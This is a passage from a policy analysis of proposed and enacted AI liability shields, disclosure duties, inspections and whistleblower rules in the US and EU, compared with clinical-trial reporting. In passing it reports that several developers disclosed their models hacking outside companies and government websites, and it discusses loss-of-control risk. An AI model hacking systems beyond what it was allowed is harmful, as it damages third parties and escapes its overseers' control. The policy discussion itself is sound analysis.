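But California already requires the largest developers to publish similar documents, so Illinois would have offered immunity for disclosures that many of them had to make anyway. An Illinois law would also have had limited effect on a national company, as Michigan's did. Illinois has about 4 per cent of the US population, so if a model's victims were spread evenly across the country and each state applied its own law, the shield would remove about 4 per cent of the developer's liability.

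According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times. On 22 May, without having voted on the bill, the Senate returned it to the committee that assigns bills for hearings.

### Certification in California

SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let California's attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. If somebody sued over an injury or property damage, the developer could have cited the certificate in its defence. The bill stalled in the state senate's appropriations committee that May.

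SB 813 would have covered many more ordinary harms than SB 3444, including injuries to a single person, so its protection could have been valuable to developers. It would also have made a certifier, rather than the developer, judge the evidence. A certifier can ask for the test results behind a summary, which a member of the public reading a model card cannot do. The main risk is that certifiers compete for customers, so a developer has a reason to pick the one that asks for less, unless the state revokes the licences of careless certifiers.

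### The FRONTIER Act protects the inspector

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, makes disclosure compulsory. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

A developer of a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations) would have to publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it released the model. It could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to send the Commerce Department a complete copy. It would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. Every three months, developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned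 more than $50 million over three years would also normally have to send the department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries would come closer than anything else in the bills to a compulsory capability forecast, because they could cover models that the public has not seen.

The strictest rules would apply to developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI and earned more than $5 billion over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence, and give it the unredacted records, staff and systems it needed. At least every six months, the organisation would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a damaging one. If the developer had limited its access in any important way, the organisation would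 have to say so in the report.

Compulsory inspection affects the chance of discovery, which earlier examples put at one in ten. At that chance, disclosure would be worthwhile for the developer in the running example only if the penalty for concealment exceeded $1.7 billion. The bill would allow penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so the developer would have to conceal its result for over four and a half years before the penalty could reach that sum. If inspectors raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a penalty of $340 million would be enough, and it could reach that in less than a year.

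However, the government could respond much more severely than in the example. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days in most cases. A developer earning $10 billion a year from the model would lose about $1.2 billion over 45 days, as much as it would owe in penalties for hiding the danger for more than three years. Hiding the danger would not rule out a later suspension, but it could delay one until the developer had fixed the fault or replaced the model.

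The bill does limit how the government can respond. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, the developer could demand a quick hearing, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. Federal officials could not restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. A developer that knows what the government can do may be more willing to report a danger than one that fears an indefinite ban.

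Verification organisations would be immune from liability for losses from a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A bank ruined by an AI cyberattack could not recover its losses from the organisation even if the organisation had lied in its report.

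There is a good argument for protecting inspectors, because a $1 billion claim could bankrupt a small testing company and few would accept the work without immunity. But immunity also means the organisation no longer has to fear damages if it does the job badly. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing its licence. The government must revoke the licence if a model the organisation verified turns out to be inadequately safe, unless the organisation had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is a conditional safe harbour that rewards inspectors for telling the regulator about weaknesses, but it may also lead them to list every conceivable one, as companies do when they warn investors about risks.

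### What developers would get from the FRONTIER Act

The bill would ban new state rules about disclosing, auditing and reporting catastrophic risks, but it would not give developers immunity from damages. It preserves generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers, which should include ordinary tort law. A developer might still try to block a lawsuit that accused it of failing to warn the public about a catastrophic risk, by arguing that the bill uses the word "requirements" and that the Supreme Court has treated damages suits as state "requirements" in medical device cases. The exception for general laws makes this argument weak, but Congress could remove the doubt by expressly preserving damages claims, as the draft law on automated vehicles does.

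The bill also gives developers limited protection for mistakes. It bans them from knowingly making inaccurate statements or creating false impressions in the public report on a new model, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Because the ban covers only what a developer knows to be inaccurate, an honest error would usually be safe without the exemption. The bill does not specify whose knowledge counts, which could leave the same gap as in the 1995 Act on company forecasts.

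Material that the government receives through the inspections would be exempt from public-records requests, but the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each regular inspection report within 30 days. Officials could ask for a review of redactions they thought too broad. The developer and the verification organisation would each have to keep the full report and supporting material for at least five years. Nothing in the bill would stop an injured person from demanding these records in discovery, so the exemption would not work as a reporting privilege.

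A plaintiff could therefore obtain an expert account of a model's weaknesses and of the developer's response to each recommendation. This would help victims, but it also gives developers a reason to dispute the wording of draft reports. They would have less reason to do so if a narrow privilege protected the report but left the underlying test data available to plaintiffs. A favourable report might also help a developer show that it had taken reasonable care, although the bill does not say how much weight a court should give the report.

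### Writing for the public or for a regulator

The idea of rewarding AI developers for reporting to government goes back to the 2024 proposal by Kolt and colleagues. Legislators have mostly taken other approaches. The RISE Act and the main route in SB 3444 reward publication, SB 813 would have rewarded passing an inspection, and the FRONTIER Act compels developers to report. None of them offers developers relief from damages specifically for sending the government a worrying test result.

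When a developer publishes a warning, professionals, researchers and competitors can all use it, and nobody has to trust a regulator to act on it. But journalists, investors and plaintiffs' lawyers will read it too, which gives the developer reason to report results in general terms. The developer also has good reason to omit the details of a dangerous capability, since criminals can read the document as well.

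*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, argues that public transparency cannot solve this problem alone because some important details ought to stay confidential. It proposes that outside auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims, and state how much assurance each audit provides. Its four levels of assurance range from a brief examination of a particular system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer. A safe harbour could use these levels to give more protection for more demanding audits. SB 3444 would instead give the same complete shield for a thorough summary as for a barely adequate one.

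### The case for more liability

Many people in Congress want to go in the opposite direction. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that nobody has settled whether the law obliges developers to stop their models from helping to cause harm, or whether users are partly to blame for the instructions they give. Developers cannot easily judge what immunity would be worth until courts or legislators answer these questions.

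Several bills would settle the question of liability in favour of injured people. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released on 7 October 2026, aims to clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their AI agents, as Wu reported. Another bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let federal and state attorneys general sue as well as private individuals, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *AI LEAD Act*. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

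Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's plan would hold companies responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, went further at a Senate hearing on 30 September and urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. He also warned that hacking laws may be hard to apply to AI agents because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard lawmakers wrote with people in mind.

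The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) describes a model bill on strict liability for catastrophes, under which victims would not have to prove that the AI model was defective. A developer that published a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of the model. Developers would therefore have less reason to publish weights to avoid responsibility, though victims would still have to show which model was involved.

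Strict liability could make disclosure less risky in some cases. If a catastrophe's cause is obvious and victims do not have to prove carelessness, they may need the developer's test results much less. Suppose the developer in the running example has a 40 per cent chance of paying damages whether or not it discloses. Its expected cost is then $200 million if it stays silent and $220 million if it discloses. If an early warning would reduce the harm by a little more than a tenth, disclosure becomes cheaper without any safe harbour. The argument does not apply where victims need the test results to prove causation, and even where the cause is obvious, the results could still lead to punitive damages.

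Strict liability would also make a conditional safe harbour more powerful. In the same example, removing 90 per cent of the liability from a developer that disclosed would reduce its costs from $220 million to $40 million, while staying silent would still cost it $200 million. Supporters of liability and supporters of safe harbours usually argue for opposing bills, but a safe harbour gives developers a reason to disclose only if they would otherwise face liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) called for more research into combining different approaches to liability.

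### A duty of care

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking those steps and could send government auditors to test its products. The government might also be able to block a model's release, subject to a challenge in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain AI risks.

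This would give the government a way to obtain test data without rewarding developers for it, but the effect would depend on what counted as proof. A regulator would learn more if it could demand all the tests or run its own, because a company that could choose its own evidence would send its best results, much as Merck sent the FDA the less worrying count of deaths. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, and that the negotiators had not published any text. It was therefore unclear whether an injured person could sue a developer for breaching the duty.

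Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would connect the duty more directly to liability. It would require developers and the businesses that deploy their systems to prevent foreseeable harm, and would move AI regulation towards product liability, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

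President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, but Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they plan to require independent testing of advanced systems and may clarify when companies are liable. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already published a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day as the CLAIM Act, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Federal bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors of the RISE and FRONTIER Acts would have to reintroduce them.

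### Do lawsuits explain why developers hold back data?

In autumn 2026, two leading developers gave outsiders access to their safety work without getting any protection from lawsuits. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

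Plaintiffs can read these reports, and a contract between a developer and an assessor does not limit plaintiffs' claims. If fear of lawsuits were the main obstacle to sharing, Anthropic would probably not have let outsiders publish findings it could not veto. The terms suggest that confidentiality matters more, at least for this kind of information. The bills' redaction provisions suggest something similar, since all the published texts let developers withhold trade secrets and most also mention security.

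Developers have also disclosed embarrassing incidents without a safe harbour. Roll Call reported that several had revealed that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites. But a hacked company may well discover the intrusion itself, so staying silent would have been risky. The government was also applying pressure. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new federal task force warned companies to report incidents involving their models immediately or face unspecified consequences.

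Voluntary access is weaker evidence of what developers would tell a regulator, because the developers chose the assessors, agreed the scope and could decide when to begin, while Congress was discussing compulsory inspections. A company with a very bad result might not have volunteered. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told the Senate in September that Congress should require embedded evaluations during development and internal use. His organisation could gain work from such a law, but he also knows what evaluators can miss when they rely on a developer's permission.

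METR and Apollo Research mainly study dangerous capabilities and the risk that people will lose control of a model. Most of the catastrophes they are concerned about have not happened, so nobody can yet sue over them, and a developer can share the results at little legal risk. Sharing data about people whom a product may already have harmed is riskier. A developer with records linking its chatbot to users' suicides has to worry about lawsuits from the families as well as about competitors, and liability could be a major reason for it to withhold the records. The RISE Act covers only professional use, and SB 3444 and the FRONTIER Act cover only catastrophes. Of the proposals for AI developers, only SB 813 would have offered a defence against those families' lawsuits, and it would have required a certificate in return rather than the records.

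## Do duties to disclose work better than liability shields?

A legislature can require a chatbot developer to hand over its records on suicidal users, and punish it for concealing them, without offering immunity in return. The best-measured duty of this kind covers clinical trials.

### Clinical trials and the unused fine

In 2007, after the Vioxx scandal, the US Congress required the sponsors of most later-stage trials of drugs and medical devices to register them on a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors must normally post a summary of the results, including adverse events, within a year of the trial's completion. The law originally allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day. Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum to $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. At that rate, a sponsor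 a year late could in theory owe more than $5 million. The duty mainly benefits doctors, patients and researchers, because the FDA receives much fuller data when a company applies for approval.

Compliance started very low and has improved. Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 13,327 trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Sponsors posted results within a year for 13.4 per cent of them, and at some point during the study for 38.3 per cent. After the government clarified the rules in 2017, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that sponsors had posted 63.8 per cent of the results due by September 2019, including 40.9 per cent that were on time. In 2026 an internal FDA analysis found no results for 29.6 per cent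 of the trials that the law very probably covered, so sponsors had posted about 70 per cent. The three analyses selected trials differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The FDA seems to have achieved this without fining anybody. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* counted 232 preliminary warnings in 13 years and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026 the agency's list, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, showed no penalties linked to those eight notices. In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

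Sponsors usually comply once they receive a warning. Califf, then FDA commissioner, wrote in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* that more than 90 per cent of over 100 preliminary warnings had led sponsors to fix the problem, and that all five formal notices up to December 2023 had ended in a resolution. But a sponsor that posts its results after a warning pays no penalty, so it can safely wait for one, and at about 18 warnings a year, one may never come. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent informal reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials.

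Public embarrassment also seems to work. In 2015 the news site STAT identified research institutions that were failing to post trial results. By 2017 those that improved most had gone from reporting 35 per cent of their trials to 76 per cent, while major research universities as a whole had gone from 58 to 77 per cent, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, later ranked 40 leading universities, and their overall reporting rate rose from 69 to 93 per cent in two years (Bruckner 2021). Neither comparison had a control group, and the institutions with the worst records had the most room to improve. A lawsuit and new FDA guidance on fines may have helped too, though the FDA sent its first formal notice only after UAEM's second count. The effect may also fade, as the University of Florida had a perfect record in UAEM's first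 ranking but was among the weaker performers in the second.

Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner in 2026, accused companies that failed to report of suppressing unfavourable results. Some surely do, but DeVito and colleagues found that companies were much more likely to report on time than universities, which have no product sales to protect. Tidmarsh notes in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that large companies have departments dedicated to this work. Much of the missing data is probably due to neglect, which a reminder can fix. A company with a damaging result has a stronger reason to resist, so the 90 per cent response to warnings may not apply to the results that matter most.

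### Europe makes silence costly in court

In most EU countries, injured people cannot search a company's files as American plaintiffs can in discovery. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives them a narrower right of access. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems.

Under the directive, a claimant must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut that presumption, and the claimant normally still has to prove that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also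 presume causation, provided the claimant shows it is likely.

Suppose these rules raise the silent developer's chance of paying damages in the running example from 10 to 40 per cent, the same as if it had disclosed. Silence would then have an expected cost of $200 million, and disclosure $220 million. The developer would still save $20 million by staying silent, but with a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a penalty of just over $200 million would make disclosure less expensive. A reporting privilege would lower the necessary penalty just as far, but injured people could expect four times as much compensation under the European rules. The example overstates the directive's benefits, because victims must suspect the product before they can ask for anything.

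A court also cannot order a company to disclose a test it never ran. The directive addresses this only indirectly, by presuming a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. This presumption could apply to a product that lacks legally required logs of its operation, which would reduce the advantage of keeping no records.

Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. A developer that skips a well-known test therefore cannot plead ignorance if the test would have revealed the defect. If the manufacturer still controls the product after the sale, for instance through software updates, later discoveries count too, so it has to keep up with the science.

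The defence encourages developers to test up to the current standard but discourages them from raising it. Suppose no existing method can detect a particular failure in AI models, and one developer is considering whether to invent a method that could. If it does not, it and its competitors can all use the defence. If it succeeds and finds the failure in its own model, it can hardly argue that the failure was undiscoverable. Publishing the method would also end the defence for its competitors, which the developer might welcome, but it would then have to apply the method to everything it sells later. This disincentive matters more for AI than for brakes, because the methods for testing AI are still immature. Member states can choose to exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the previous directive.

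### What AI developers must tell officials

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to require developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety information. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that it passed after legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments.

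Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These reports and summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The state therefore receives the developer's account of its internal assessments, but does not automatically receive the test results behind them.

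New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect in January 2027 and largely follow California's model of public frameworks and incident reports to the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that both give developers less time to report an incident and allow larger fines for repeat violations. Illinois passed SB 315 in the same session in which the liability shield in SB 3444 stalled. Illinois is also the first state to require an annual independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. That requirement starts in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

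The EU AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it give the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time of release, with evaluation results and the reasoning behind the decision to release. They may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, and officials must keep it confidential.

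The code also requires developers to estimate when they will first have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have already built, which amounts to a compulsory capability forecast. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

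| Law | Deadline for incident reports | Official recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
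| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

The developer in the running example will disclose only if the expected penalty for staying silent exceeds $170 million. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a $1 million fine adds $100,000 to that expected penalty. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which adds $150 million and is nearly enough without any safe harbour.

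It is too early to say whether officials will use these powers. The Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026, and neither it nor California appears to have announced a fine against one. Developers have published the frameworks that California requires, but the public cannot see how many incidents they have reported. The state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. The group could make the accusation only because the framework was public, and outsiders cannot check the confidential filings in the same way.

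### Minimal compliance, less testing and unread reports

Opponents of disclosure duties argue that companies will file as little as they can, and evidence from the trial database gives them some support. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only half of the completed trials with posted results gave an estimate of the treatment's effect or a measure of statistical significance for the main outcome. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (2020) compared the database with articles in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74 per cent of trials, though these were not necessarily important or deliberate.

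The AI laws are more vulnerable to this problem than the trial law. A trial sponsor has to name its main outcome when it registers, so a reader can tell if the result is missing. In California, a developer writes its own framework and breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework, so it has a reason to promise little. Independent audits are the obvious remedy, but they will miss weak promises if they only check whether the developer kept them.

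The theory that compulsory disclosure discourages testing is harder to check. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the number of studies behind each new drug had fallen since 2016, and that from 2017, when the stricter reporting rules took effect, the most common number was one. However, the FDA was also becoming more flexible about the evidence it would accept, which is a more likely explanation.

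A regulator can avoid the problem by requiring companies to run the tests as well as disclose the results. The FDA often does this when it approves a drug that still raises questions. Research summarised in RAPS's *Study* in July 2026 found that companies had completed such studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined and had published most of the results. But Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found many studies behind schedule or overdue, with the products already in use. The EU AI Act also requires evaluations, but there is no agreement yet on what a complete evaluation of an AI model would include, so officials may struggle to identify what is missing.

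Regulators may also lack the staff to read what they receive or notice what is missing. UAEM asked the FDA to issue at least 250 preliminary warnings a year. The agency refused in 2024, explaining that no software could reliably identify which trials the law covered, so staff had to check confidential documents by hand. To impose a fine, it would have to gather evidence, find witnesses and go through a hearing and possibly several appeals. It had earlier told Congress that other inspections might do more for public health.

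UAEM's *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States* argues that the shortage is partly a matter of choice. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, uses an automated quarterly report to find possible violations. By February 2023 it had sent 317 letters, compared with the FDA's 92. Outsiders have also done some of the work at no cost to the government. DeVito and colleagues maintain a public tracker of overdue trials, which UAEM used for its ranking. Outsiders cannot check AI developers' confidential reports, so if the officials responsible for them are too few or lack technical expertise, a poor report may go unnoticed for years.

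### Employees who know what the tests found

An employee who has seen the results can reveal that a report is missing or that a published one is misleading. Whistleblowers therefore make a duty to disclose more effective by raising the chance that officials discover concealment. They can also make an otherwise ineffective safe harbour work if it has a withholding exception. In the running example, such a safe harbour is too weak if a company that hides a result has a 3 per cent chance of paying damages, but strong enough if the chance is 10 per cent.

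SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to a responsible manager, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. This leaves out an engineer on another team who happens to see a test result. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell those who use it what happens to their reports. Illinois has similar provisions, but New York's act does not, so employees there have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In the EU, the general rules protecting whistleblowers have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has its own channel for anonymous reports.

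Protection from dismissal may not be enough, because a whistleblower can still lose friends, future jobs and valuable shares. Under US vehicle safety law, someone from the industry who reports a serious violation can also receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. In 2021 NHTSA awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had told it about engine defects. California's AI law offers no such reward. Even if it did, 30 per cent of its $1 million maximum fine would be only $300,000, which might not tempt a well-paid researcher with shares in the company.

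Rewards can encourage people to report externally before the company has a chance to fix the problem, and some reports will be mistaken. Whistleblowers also cannot disclose dangers that a company has avoided learning about. An employee can report, as Meta's former researchers did, that managers cancelled a test, but cannot supply its results.

### Combining a duty with a safe harbour

Duties to disclose and safe harbours suit different kinds of information. A regulator can require results it can describe in advance, such as deaths in a trial or scores on a specified test of hacking ability. It cannot easily write a duty to report a danger nobody has thought of, or punish a company for failing to mention one. A safe harbour gives a company that finds such a danger a reason to report it before a rule requires it.

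When a duty covers a result, a safe harbour can lower the penalty needed for compliance to a realistic level. In the running example, a reporting privilege lowers it to about $200 million. If auditors and whistleblowers also raise the chance of discovery from one in ten to three in ten, about $67 million is enough. European fines for the largest developers could be well above that, but penalties under the American state laws would still be far too small unless officials could count many separate violations.

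The timing of any discount matters too. When the FDA considers a fine for missing trial results, it takes into account whether the sponsor corrected the problem after a warning, so sponsors lose little by waiting for one. The EPA's chemical programme of 1991 offered its low fixed penalties only to companies that signed up and searched their files by a deadline. The FDA could similarly waive fines for sponsors that post overdue results within, say, 90 days, and actually fine some of those that do not.

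An AI regulator could waive its own fines on similar terms for developers that correct a late or incomplete report before anyone else exposes it. It could also give a narrow legal privilege to the copy they send the regulator. Injured people could still sue and get access to the underlying tests. A developer that held back some of the results would lose both protections, and its own safety staff would be well placed to report the omission.
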